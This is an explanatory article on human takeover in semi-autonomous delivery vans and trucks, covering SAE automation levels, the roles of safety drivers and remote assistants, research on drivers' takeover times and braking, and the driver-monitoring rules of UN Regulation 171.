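# Human takeover and staged automation in commercial delivery vehicles

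## Who drives a semi-autonomous delivery vehicle

A semi-autonomous delivery vehicle is a van or truck that carries goods while a person and a computer divide the work of driving. These vehicles range from small electric pods at neighbourhood speeds to tractor-trailers on highways. In some, software steers while a driver constantly watches the road. In others, the software does all the driving and a person in the cab waits for a signal to take over. A developer's prototype carries a trained employee who corrects the software's mistakes. A few vehicles run with an empty cab, and a person in an office can send guidance over a data link.

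The word "semi-autonomous" doesn't distinguish between these arrangements, and "autonomous" is hardly better. The engineering body SAE International avoids "autonomous" in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), because some people reserve it for vehicles that can drive anywhere and others apply it to any automation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does use the word. In its *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for testing such vehicles, an "autonomous vehicle" can be one that still needs a qualified person ready to drive. It is clearer to state who watches the road, who must respond to a failure, and where that person sits.

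Most of the vocabulary for describing who drives a semi-autonomous delivery vehicle comes from SAE's J3016. SAE published a new edition in September 2026, but California's rules cite the April 2021 edition, and the DMV's own definitions closely follow that earlier edition.

### The driving task, operating conditions and fallback

The driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task") is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; detecting objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres such as lane changes; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes decisions about where to go, when to leave and which stops to make, so software that plans a courier's round does not automate driving. Automatic emergency braking does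 not count as driving automation either, because it acts only momentarily and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

A system's operating conditions (its "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather, hours and traffic for which the manufacturer designs it. One of SAE's examples is a freight truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daytime and on prescribed roads. The system is not meant to drive outside those limits, but in practice the limits can be imprecise. A highway system that needs visible lane lines may use its map and other sensors to continue through a short stretch of faded paint, and request help only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

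Fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or when the vehicle is leaving its operating conditions. A person who performs the fallback can either keep driving by hand or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. An automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while engaged, completes its own fallback by reaching that state.

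Driving and fallback are separate abilities. A truck might drive itself well on a highway and pull over wherever the shoulder is clear, but have no safe way to stop where there is no shoulder, so a person has to be available to take over on those stretches.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (automated driving wherever a typical human could reasonably drive). At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for delivery, and they differ in who watches the road and who responds to a failure.

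At Level 2, which SAE calls "partial driving automation", the human is still the driver. These systems are often called driver assistance, although SAE uses that name for Level 1. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed together, but by design it detects only some of what happens on the road, and the driver has to notice the rest and act on it. The driver cannot rely on a warning, because the system may not give one for an event it cannot detect.

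At Level 3, the system monitors the road and a person responds to failures. This person doesn't have to supervise the system, but must be qualified to drive, able to drive, and receptive to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. SAE compares being receptive to noticing a telephone ring without having been listening for it. After the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds, though how long people need to take over is contested. Some failures occur without a request. If a front tyre bursts and the truck pulls hard to the left, for example, SAE expects the person to feel it and take over.

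At Level 4, the system both drives and serves as the fallback within its operating conditions, so anyone on board is a passenger. For example, as a truck with a Level 4 system for highways only nears its exit, it may alert the person in the driver's seat that they will soon need to drive. If that person has fallen asleep, the truck must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat must stay awake because they are the fallback.

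The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* uses new wording in its short descriptions of automation levels. It describes Level 3 as automated driving with human driving needed "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and Level 4 as automated driving with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk". The Level 4 wording leaves room for a person to drive for convenience, for instance to finish a trip after the highway ends. SAE cautions that these short descriptions are not the definitions.

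The SAE levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, and SAE rejects the common reading of them as a ranking of quality. There are no intermediate levels such as 2.5. A system that can pull over safely in most places but not all is Level 3, however good it is. A truck with nobody in it is also Level 3, not Level 4, if it relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback.

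Automation levels also describe functions rather than whole vehicles, so one van can operate at several levels in an afternoon. Regulators still base rules on these levels. China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, in force from July 2027, covers both goods and passenger vehicles, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

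### The people involved

Five human roles recur in delivery fleets. The table follows the definitions of SAE International and, for the safety driver, of California DMV.

| Role | Where the person sits | What the person watches | How quickly the person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Driver's seat | The road and the system, continuously | At once, without waiting for an alert |
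| Driver who takes over on request (Level 3) | Usually the driver's seat; SAE also allows a remote position | Not the road; must notice takeover requests and obvious faults | Promptly; the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after a request |
| Safety driver (test vehicle) | Driver's seat | The road, the vehicle and the system, continuously | Immediately, at any time |
| Remote assistant | Away from the driver's seat, typically in an operations centre | The situation that the vehicle has reported, for example through its cameras | No time limit in the definition; the system keeps the driving task |
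| Remote driver | Anywhere but the driver's controls, often at a remote console | The road, during any period of remote driving | In real time, as in a cab |

Remote assistants and remote drivers are easy to confuse, but only remote drivers steer and brake. Suppose a driverless van stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the van's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the system that it may proceed. The system then drives on by itself. A remote driver operates the vehicle from outside the cab, occasionally from beside it. SAE does not count this as automation, since a human is driving. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee counted these two terms among the more important changes in the 2021 edition.

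California's definition also allows the remote assistant to alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The job has recently begun to develop professional norms. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE, published voluntary guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants. The consortium describes the guidance as a common baseline (AVSC, 2026).

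### Why a Level 4 test truck looks like a Level 2 truck

The two trucks look the same from the next lane. Each steers itself while a person in the driver's seat watches the road, ready to take the wheel. In both trucks, that person has nearly the same instructions, to supervise continuously and intervene immediately when needed.

Level 2 trucks and Level 4 prototypes differ in what their makers intend to sell. A Level 2 truck will always have a supervising driver, so its engineers can leave hard cases to that driver. If the system fails to react to an unusual obstacle, it may be working as designed. The same failure in a Level 4 prototype is a defect, because the safety driver is there only until the developer has shown that the truck can operate without one. A Level 4 truck also needs equipment that a Level 2 truck doesn't, such as backup power or computing that lets it stop safely after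 a fault.

SAE International classifies a system by the level of automation it is designed to have in production, and says it is incorrect to label a Level 4 prototype Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. The California DMV similarly holds that an autonomous test vehicle keeps that status even when a person monitors it and performs the fallback.

Under this rule, the manufacturer declares the intent, and SAE concedes that no set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level. A company could therefore call its truck Level 4 years before the truck can safely run alone, or call it Level 2 to avoid the rules for automated vehicles. To guard against misuse of the Level 2 label, California allows the DMV to consult any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, when it decides whether a vehicle falls under its rules. It is harder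 to use a definition to stop companies from overstating a truck's abilities. A "Level 4" label on a truck with a safety driver indicates what the company is trying to build, but very little about how close it has come.

### Pods, vans, box trucks and heavy trucks

Automated delivery mainly uses four kinds of vehicle. Low-speed pods carry groceries or parcels over short distances, and some have no driver's controls. California classes an autonomous vehicle as low-speed if its top speed is above 20 and up to 25 miles per hour. Parcel vans travel faster and make many stops, mostly on city and residential streets. Box trucks, which have a cargo body fixed behind the cab, often run between a warehouse and the same few shops. Heavy trucks haul trailers between freight terminals, mainly on highways.

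Speed changes the problem most directly. If a person needs five seconds to take over, the pod travels about 56 metres in that time at 25 miles per hour, and the highway truck travels about 145 metres at 65. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the same vehicle has nearly seven times as much at 65 miles per hour as at 25.

That energy increases in direct proportion to weight. Heavier vehicles also tend to be larger, which leaves them fewer places to stop. A pod fits at almost any kerb, whereas a tractor-trailer needs a long, wide, empty shoulder. California classifies commercial vehicles as heavy-duty from a maximum loaded weight of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). That puts many box trucks in the same legal class as tractor-trailers, although the two may operate on quite different roads.

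The route can affect technical difficulty more than the level of automation does. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International uses them to show that a high level on a simple course can be technically easier than Level 3 on open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather. A box truck that repeats one route is also easier to automate, because its developer can study every junction and loading bay on the way and leave out roads that are too difficult. A parcel van doesn't have this advantage, because its addresses change daily and its streets are full of parked cars, cyclists and children.

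Heavy trucks on a "direct route" avoid much of the clutter of residential streets, but the mistakes that remain happen at highway speed. California defines a direct route as the most efficient path between places such as hubs, distribution centres and fuelling stations, with no detours or stops except for compliance, safety or servicing.

### From depot to doorstep

A hypothetical delivery shows how the roles pass from one party to another. At each point, it is more exact to ask who performs the driving task than who is "in control". SAE discourages the phrase "in control" because "control" has one meaning in engineering and several others in law.

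The van has a Level 2 function for main roads and a Level 3 function for congested highways. A delivery worker checks the van at the depot and drives it out of the yard manually. On the main road, the worker switches on the Level 2 function. The system steers and holds the speed, but the worker is still the driver and brakes when the van follows another vehicle too closely through a bend.

When traffic thickens on the highway, the worker engages the Level 3 function. The system now performs the whole driving task, so the worker can look away from the road but not fall asleep. A few miles on, police are directing traffic off the highway because of a crash, a situation this system cannot handle. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds while the worker looks up, takes the wheel and becomes the driver again. If the worker had not responded, the van might have stopped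 in its lane with its hazard lights on. SAE treats such a stop as a last resort, distinct from a proper fallback.

The worker leaves the highway, drives the residential streets by hand, parks, and carries the parcel to the door.

A Level 4 van could make the same trip with nobody aboard. A dispatcher engages the system at the depot, and the system then performs both the driving task and the fallback. At unannounced roadworks, it stops and requests help. A remote assistant marks out a path around the barriers, and the system drives along it. Later a fault occurs, and the system performs the fallback by parking the van at the roadside with its hazard lamps flashing. If a remote driver then drives the van back to the depot over a wireless link, that person is performing the driving task.

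Even when the automation works without faults, the van only takes the parcel as far as the kerb. The SAE levels don't cover carrying it to the door, which is also the driver's job. An operator that removes the driver must either persuade customers to come out to the van or find someone else to carry parcels to the door.

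## How a driver takes over when the system asks

Researchers judge a Level 3 driver's response to a takeover request by three measures. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. The time budget runs from the request to the moment when the system can no longer cope or the vehicle reaches the hazard. Takeover quality is how well the driver then controls the vehicle, such as how hard they brake, how close they come to a collision and how steadily they hold the lane. A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by swerving into the next lane without checking the mirror.

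### From the request to a steady vehicle

Suppose a truck is driving itself along a highway and a crash has blocked its lane. The sensors detect the blockage, and the software determines that the situation is beyond its limits. The truck then issues a takeover request, usually a tone and a dashboard message. The truck keeps driving while the driver responds, and it may begin to slow down.

Most drivers look up first, then reach for the wheel, then steer or brake. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, timed these steps in a real heavy truck on a German test track. In 162 takeovers that began with the driver's hands off the wheel, drivers looked at the road after 0.36 seconds on average, touched the wheel after 0.73 seconds and made a first steering or pedal input after 1.09 seconds. The order sometimes varied, and a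 few drivers had their hands on the wheel while still reading the dashboard.

Drivers usually need longer to understand the traffic around them than to touch the controls. They have to find out what is ahead, who is alongside and what those vehicles will probably do next. *Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021), a doctoral thesis on takeovers in cars and trucks, cites an experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter in which people watching video clips of traffic needed up to 20 seconds to understand the scene adequately. Most drivers touch the controls long before that, so they often act without fully understanding the traffic. The thesis also cites Gold and colleagues (2013), who found that drivers given 7 seconds to take over checked their mirrors less and made riskier evasive manoeuvres than people who had been driving by hand.

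After the first input, the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre and settle the vehicle, and the time this takes can vary even when the reaction time does not. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator study of 30 people that varied visibility, how closely they followed the vehicle ahead and how that vehicle accelerated. None of these factors significantly changed the reaction time, which averaged 3.12 seconds, but the following distance and the other vehicle's acceleration changed how long people then took to control the car. In one of Zhang's simulator experiments, truck drivers' steering and speed settled within 10 to 20 seconds of the takeover, but they kept widening the gap to the truck ahead for more than a minute.

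### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found no single takeover time that applies to all situations. This is partly because researchers measure to different endpoints. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others until the driver presses a button. The review measures until the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters commonly detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent.

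The widest range of takeover times comes from a meta-analysis that also forms a chapter of Zhang's thesis. Across 520 cases from the literature, mean takeover times ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. These are means for groups of drivers, so some individuals took longer than 19.79 seconds. Four vehicle manufacturers reported a separate set of 1,143 takeovers, and their mean times ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

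The average takeover time is a poor guide to a safe time budget. Most people respond within a few seconds, but a minority need far longer, and a budget that suits the average driver gives them too little time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which models mean times from 18 variables, cautions that its model may not identify a safe time span, because collisions usually depend on how long the individual takes.

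In their review, Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that affect takeover time and sort them into the demands of the situation, such as traffic and weather, and the capability of the driver, such as fatigue and experience. Drivers take over more slowly in heavier traffic. The review cites Körber and colleagues (2016), who found that young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The effect of age is less consistent. Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger ones, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference.

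In car studies, drivers using a hand-held device take roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds longer to take over than drivers doing a task that leaves their hands free, according to Zhang. Drivers respond faster when a collision is close, but they also steer and brake more abruptly, which is one reason a short takeover time is not in itself a sign of safety.

### Professional truck drivers

There is much less research on truck drivers than on car drivers, and the two most detailed sources give very different takeover times. In the test-track study, Lotz and colleagues analysed data from 20 professional drivers, all men, with an average age of 47. Each drove a prototype Mercedes-Benz Actros at about 90 km/h. The automation worked only on the track's 4-kilometre straights, where the drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet mounted in the centre of the cab.

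In an experiment by Lotz and colleagues, a yellow alert with a 10-second countdown warned drivers of a steep curve ahead. A red alert meant they had to take control at once, and in some trials the experimenters also made the truck jerk to the right. During the main part of the experiment, drivers whose hands were off the wheel always made a first input within 2.31 seconds. With the jerk, the average fell to 0.84 seconds. The researchers regard these times as probably the fastest possible in such scenarios. The drivers had no obstacle to avoid, and a light turn of the wheel was enough for most takeovers. The jerk may also have triggered a reflex before the driver had decided what to do.

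Zhang's thesis compares truck and car drivers more closely. Two experiments used the same moving-base simulator at the Dutch research organisation TNO, once with a car cabin and 18 car drivers and once with a truck cabin and 22 professional truck drivers. The automated vehicle followed another vehicle at a gap of 0.8 seconds. After four or eight minutes, it issued a takeover request. Drivers had no time limit and pressed a button when they felt ready.

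| Activity before the request | Car drivers: mean and range (seconds) | Truck drivers: mean and range (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 2.66 (1.60–4.55) | 2.45 (1.75–3.80) |
| Using a hand-held tablet | 4.43 (2.15–8.32) | 5.53 (3.62–8.54) |
| Resting with eyes closed | 4.26 (1.96–9.56) | 5.42 (2.19–11.31) |

The truck drivers were not faster overall, although Lotz and colleagues had suggested that professional experience might explain the short times they had measured. The truck drivers tended to be slower with the tablet because they took longer to free their hands. Video showed that several had to put on or take off glasses, and took longer than others to pause their task and shut down the screen before putting the tablet aside. After resting, some adjusted their seats before taking over. Zhang suggests that age, less familiarity with tablets and the larger cab may all have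 contributed.

Zhang and her colleagues repeated the truck experiment with a new group of drivers and a tablet fixed to the console. Drivers using the fixed tablet took control an average of 2.8 seconds sooner than those who had held one in the earlier experiment. A fleet rule about where drivers keep phones or tablets could therefore save more time than a better alarm.

Truck drivers differed from car drivers once they had control. In some trials, the vehicle ahead braked 3 seconds after the button press. Truck drivers who had been using the tablet hit the brake after 1.03 seconds on average, compared with 1.86 seconds for car drivers, and they braked less hard. Nobody in either group crashed. In trials without this braking, truck drivers waited about 5 to 8 seconds before touching the accelerator, compared with 1 to 1.5 seconds for car drivers, and the gap ahead of the trucks grew as a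 result. After using the tablet, truck drivers also wandered more within the lane for the first 10 seconds.

The comparison is imperfect because the trucks travelled at 80 km/h and the cars at 100 km/h, and the truck drivers were older. The drivers could also take their time, so the results reveal little about how fast they would move in an emergency. More recent truck results are scarce. NCST, a transport research centre at the University of California, Davis, describes a project that combines interviews with truck drivers and a simulator study of systems that monitor a driver's mental state and intervene.

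### How far a simulator result carries to the road

Most takeover experiments use simulators because it would be unsafe to expose distracted drivers to a real crash. Simulators may change how people behave. Lotz and colleagues point out that participants know they cannot be hurt and may treat the simulator as a game. People may also underestimate speed in a virtual environment, according to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, and this could affect when and how hard they brake.

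For truck drivers, the evidence from the track is fairly reassuring. Lotz and colleagues measured an average first reaction of 1.09 seconds in a real truck, close to the 1.35 seconds in their earlier simulator study of 755 urgent takeovers. However, both experiments used prepared drivers and short periods of automation, and on the track an experimenter and a safety engineer were also in the cab.

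Liang and colleagues find a larger gap for cars. They calculate that the takeovers manufacturers reported averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the experimental literature. The simulator may explain only part of this gap, since the manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road, while many experiments gave people a phone or tablet. Simulator studies are better evidence for which conditions slow drivers down than for exactly how many seconds a vehicle should allow.

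None of these experiments tested couriers in delivery vans. A small van handles more like a car than like a heavy truck, but a courier holding a parcel scanner would probably have the same delay in taking over as a truck driver holding a tablet.

### What a late reaction costs in braking

The cost of a slow takeover can be worked out from the braking it leaves the driver to do. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed *v* when it issues the request, the hazard is a distance *d* ahead, and the driver starts to brake after *t* seconds. The vehicle has already covered a distance of *vt* by then. To stop just short of the hazard, it needs a constant deceleration of

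*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − *vt*))

At 65 mph (29 m/s), a 7-second time budget means the hazard is about 203 metres ahead when the system asks the driver to take over. A driver who brakes after 3 seconds has 116 metres left and must decelerate at 3.6 m/s² to stop in time, while braking after 5 seconds leaves 58 metres and requires 7.3 m/s².

Because *d* equals speed multiplied by the time budget *T*, the formula simplifies to *a* = *v* / (2(*T* − *t*)). The required braking rises in proportion to speed and doubles if the time left after the driver acts is halved. Liang and colleagues call this remaining time the takeover buffer.

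| Driver brakes after | Deceleration needed with a 7-second budget | Deceleration needed with a 10-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 3.6 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 4.8 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 7.3 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

Zhang's braking trials give a rough idea of how hard a truck can brake. Car drivers reached decelerations of up to 8.28 m/s². Truck drivers' peaks averaged about 6.1 m/s², and none exceeded 6.22 m/s², which was probably the limit of the simulated truck. The driver who waits 5 seconds could therefore stop the simulated car in time but not the truck, which would reach the hazard at about 11 m/s (25 mph) even with full braking. To stop in time, the truck driver would have to brake within about 4.7 seconds of the request.

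The slowest driver on the test track, at 2.31 seconds, would meet that limit easily. The average truck driver with a hand-held tablet, at 5.53 seconds, would miss it, although those drivers had no reason to hurry. The calculation also assumes that the brakes reach full force at once on a dry, level road, so a truck may need more room to stop than calculated. But many systems start to slow down during the request, and a driver with a clear lane alongside can steer around the hazard instead.

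### An experiment on how much time to allow

If some drivers need 2 seconds to take over and others need 5, a fixed time budget will be too short for some or longer than others need. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose that the system predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. To find out how large the buffer should be, they tested 57 people, aged 18 to 72, in a fixed-base simulator at Delft University of Technology.

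The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway. Participants meanwhile tracked the position of a blue box on a screen and pressed a button when it matched the current position, the previous one or the one two steps back, depending on the difficulty. Each person went through nine takeovers, one for each combination of the three difficulty levels and three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre).

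Between 30 and 60 seconds into each drive, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", always 7 seconds before it would reach a crash on the road ahead. The participant had to steer around it and return to the lane. The experimenters recorded the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the shortest time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit the obstacle at its current speed. They also asked participants how risky the takeover felt, how satisfied they were with it and how much more or less time they would have liked.

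Every driver avoided the crash, but heavier traffic made all six measures worse. Harder screen tasks had a smaller effect. They made drivers feel less safe and less satisfied and brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, or whether they felt they had enough time.

Takeovers went best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Drivers then felt almost no risk, with little difference between 5 and 6 seconds. Most participants still wanted more total time than the 7 seconds they had. Those who took over quickly preferred a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and those who took 3 seconds or longer preferred 5.30 seconds. Liang and colleagues proposed a rule that adds the preferred buffer to the time the driver is expected to need to take over. It would allow 8.35 seconds in total for a driver expected to need 2 seconds, and 9.30 for one expected to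 need 4. On average, the rule's error in predicting the total time participants said they wanted was 13 percent lower than that of a fixed 7 seconds.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the rule than it appears from these numbers. Every request came 7 seconds ahead, so drivers had a 6-second buffer only if they reacted within a second. The takeovers with large buffers were therefore the quick ones, and they may have gone well because the driver was more alert or the road was emptier. The result does not show that a slow driver with an extra 3 seconds would do equally well. The researchers acknowledge that participants never experienced the longer budgets they asked for.

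### Is a longer budget always safer?

Giving drivers only a short time to take over is dangerous. The studies tabulated in the review recommend anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds, and most recommend the longest time they tested. On public roads, Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, and some regulations set a minimum.

Drivers take over slightly later when they have a longer time budget, but they use little of the extra time. In figures that Liang and colleagues take from Wu and colleagues (2024), drivers with a 3-second budget took over after 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers with 15 seconds took over after 3.08. The longer budget left them with nearly 12 seconds to spare instead of less than one.

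The benefit of a longer warning appears to level off. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it, or go back to what they were doing. In a study of two-stage warnings that the Delft researchers cite, people with 9 seconds between the warnings paid more attention to their other task than people with 7.

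Based on such findings, Liang and colleagues propose that takeover results follow an upside-down U, improving as the time budget grows and then slowly declining. They have not yet measured this curve, and the decline they describe mainly affects comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high. More time may therefore not always be safer, but the evidence that too little time causes crashes is much stronger than the evidence that too much time does.

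The system can warn the driver only as early as it can recognise a problem. At 65 mph, a vehicle travels about 435 metres in 15 seconds. The system can easily use a map to predict a highway exit or the end of the approved route at that distance, but debris behind another truck may be invisible until much later. *When there is no rush to take over* describes tests of multi-stage requests for planned takeovers at freeway exits, where drivers have time to take in the traffic before they act. The system can't give that much notice of an unexpected obstacle, so the vehicle may have to brake or steer by itself while it alerts the driver.

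### How to design the alert

A driver who is reading may miss a light on the dashboard, so most systems combine signals for different senses. The review tabulates results from Yoon and colleagues (2019), in which people watching a video took over after an average of 2.42 seconds with a visual alert alone, 2.23 seconds with sound alone and 1.97 seconds with both. Adding vibration to both only reduced the average to 1.95 seconds. Individual times varied by about a second either way, so they differed more between drivers than between types of signal.

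Designers also use sound and colour to indicate urgency. On the test track, the yellow alert pulsed during its countdown, while the red alert was a continuous tone. Lotz and colleagues replaced the final yellow alert with a red one to see whether the surprise would change how drivers responded, but they first steered or used a pedal no faster or slower than before. By then, near the end of a roughly 45-minute drive, the drivers seem to have learned a single response to any alert. That is useful if they should always grab the wheel, but less useful if one alert calls for hard braking and another for a calm lane change.

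A louder or earlier alert does little to tell the driver what is wrong. The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety research charity, has studied a system that guides the driver's gaze towards possible hazards during the takeover. This is meant to help with the slower part of the takeover, when the driver is trying to understand the traffic.

If the driver may be asleep, the alert must also wake them. The simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let people recline at 45 degrees and, on some drives, sleep. When they had to take over, the system raised the seat, showed a red steering wheel and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every 5 seconds and became continuous for the last 5. When the 30 seconds ran out, the vehicle came to a standstill. A Level 3 driver has to stay awake, so an alert like this is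 better suited to a system that can stop safely if nobody responds.

### After a long automated stretch

A freight driver might spend hours with the automation on, but the main experiments last only minutes. The Delft participants received a takeover request within a minute. At 90 km/h, each straight on the test track took less than 3 minutes, and Zhang's truck drivers had at most 8 minutes of automation before a request. Lotz and colleagues thought their drivers had too much to do to become tired, but did not measure tiredness.

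Zhang reports that all the extremely long takeover times (above 8.6 seconds) in the two truck experiments came from drivers who had been resting with their eyes closed and seemed to have fallen asleep, even in those few minutes. The longest was 13.27 seconds, in the experiment with the fixed tablet. In the only collision in that experiment, one of these resting drivers hit the truck ahead when it braked just after the takeover.

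Drivers who are tired but awake can also take over less well. The Delft researchers cite Feldhütter and colleagues, who gave fatigued and alert drivers 5 seconds to take over and found that the fatigued drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing. Drivers who must supervise continuously, such as test crews, have a related problem staying attentive.

Automation can also change a driver's habits for a while after it ends. Vehicles in an automated convoy leave smaller gaps than most people would choose, and drivers get used to them. In an experiment by Skottke and colleagues (2014) that Zhang cites, car drivers followed other vehicles more closely than usual for about 10 kilometres, or roughly 6 minutes, after leaving such a convoy. Zhang's truck drivers were still following more closely than in their earlier manual drive a minute after they took over, when her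 observations ended. The effect was strongest in those who had been watching the truck ahead, even though they had taken over the fastest.

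## What the law requires of drivers and systems at takeover

When a person takes over a production vehicle, two bodies of law apply. Approval rules specify how the vehicle must monitor the driver, when it must warn them, and what it must do if they don't respond. Traffic and liability laws cover the person and determine who pays or faces prosecution after a crash.

Many countries take their vehicle approval rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum writes regulations under a 1958 treaty. When one participating country approves a vehicle type under a UN regulation, the others that apply that regulation accept the approval. The regulations put passenger vehicles in category M and goods vehicles in category N. Most parcel vans are N1 (up to 3.5 tonnes fully loaded), while N2 covers goods vehicles from 3.5 to 12 tonnes and N3 covers heavier ones.

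### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2. It applies to all vehicles in categories M and N, from small vans to the heaviest trucks. The driver always remains responsible for the vehicle, so there is no takeover in the Level 3 sense. The regulation requires the system to keep the driver attentive enough to correct it.

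The system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes are directed at an area relevant to driving. If it can't determine where their eyes are directed, it must use the direction of their head. Manufacturers decide which areas are relevant, but they can't include the dashboard or instrument panel, so a courier who reads the next address off a dashboard screen counts as looking away. To count as attentive again, the driver must look back for at least 0.2 seconds. Manufacturers also need a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly glance up briefly and then look away.

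Above 10 km/h, the system must escalate its warnings until the driver responds. The table shows the latest time for each step, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off, eyes not confirmed on the road | Hands off, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
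| Order to take direct control | 13 seconds | Not required | Not required |
| System begins to stop the vehicle | 18 seconds | 25 seconds | 30 seconds |

These are upper limits, and a manufacturer may warn earlier or skip straight to a stronger warning, but the limits are still generous. At 90 km/h, a truck whose driver is looking at a phone travels 125 metres before the first warning is due and 450 metres before the system has to begin stopping. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, published by the road-safety group European Transport Safety Council, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Regulation 171 lets a driver look away for more than twice that long before a warning is required.

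If the driver never responds, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Systems that can change lanes on their own or after the driver confirms must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway when this is safe. Simpler systems may stop in their current lane.

Manufacturers must also lock out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The lockout must begin, at the latest, once the system has begun more than one such stop, and it lasts until the vehicle is next started. A long-haul driver could therefore lose the system for hours, while a courier who switches off the engine at every address would get it back after the next delivery.

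Regulation 171 doesn't set a fixed amount of time for the driver to respond when the system reaches its limits. If the system detects a limit ahead, it must tell the driver with "appropriate lead time", and if it has already passed one, it must tell the driver immediately. It must withdraw its help in a way the driver can control, and the driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms. UNECE also accepts that a system may be unable to detect some of its limits. The manufacturer must list these and persuade the approval authority that the system is safe anyway, but in practice the driver is responsible for noticing them.

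Manufacturers specify the maximum sideways acceleration at which the system can keep the vehicle in its lane. This value can be at most 3 m/s² for cars and small vans and 2.5 m/s² for heavier vehicles. At 90 km/h, a truck reaches 2.5 m/s² on a bend with a radius of 250 metres. On a tighter bend, either the truck slows down or the driver has to steer.

### Hands-off driving and the 02 series

The original Regulation 171 expects drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. UNECE has since loosened this through major revisions called "series of amendments". The 01 series lets systems operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel and lets them begin manoeuvres themselves, according to *UN R171* (2024), an entry on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs. The series took effect in September 2025 under the treaty procedure described in a United Nations notice (2025).

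UNECE's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) approved a draft 02 series in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote that June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the draft covers manoeuvres that the system starts on non-highway roads and manoeuvres made with the driver's hands off the wheel. It also strengthens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), these rules would let a vehicle overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would need to keep them on it elsewhere, including in cities.

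With this change, the van can change lanes without the driver's approval, so instead of checking the mirror and then agreeing, the driver has to spot a bad decision and stop it. The 2024 text already included a notice period for such manoeuvres, under which the system should, where possible, inform the driver at least 3 seconds ahead. On a city street, a courier would have those 3 seconds to look for a cyclist in the next lane.

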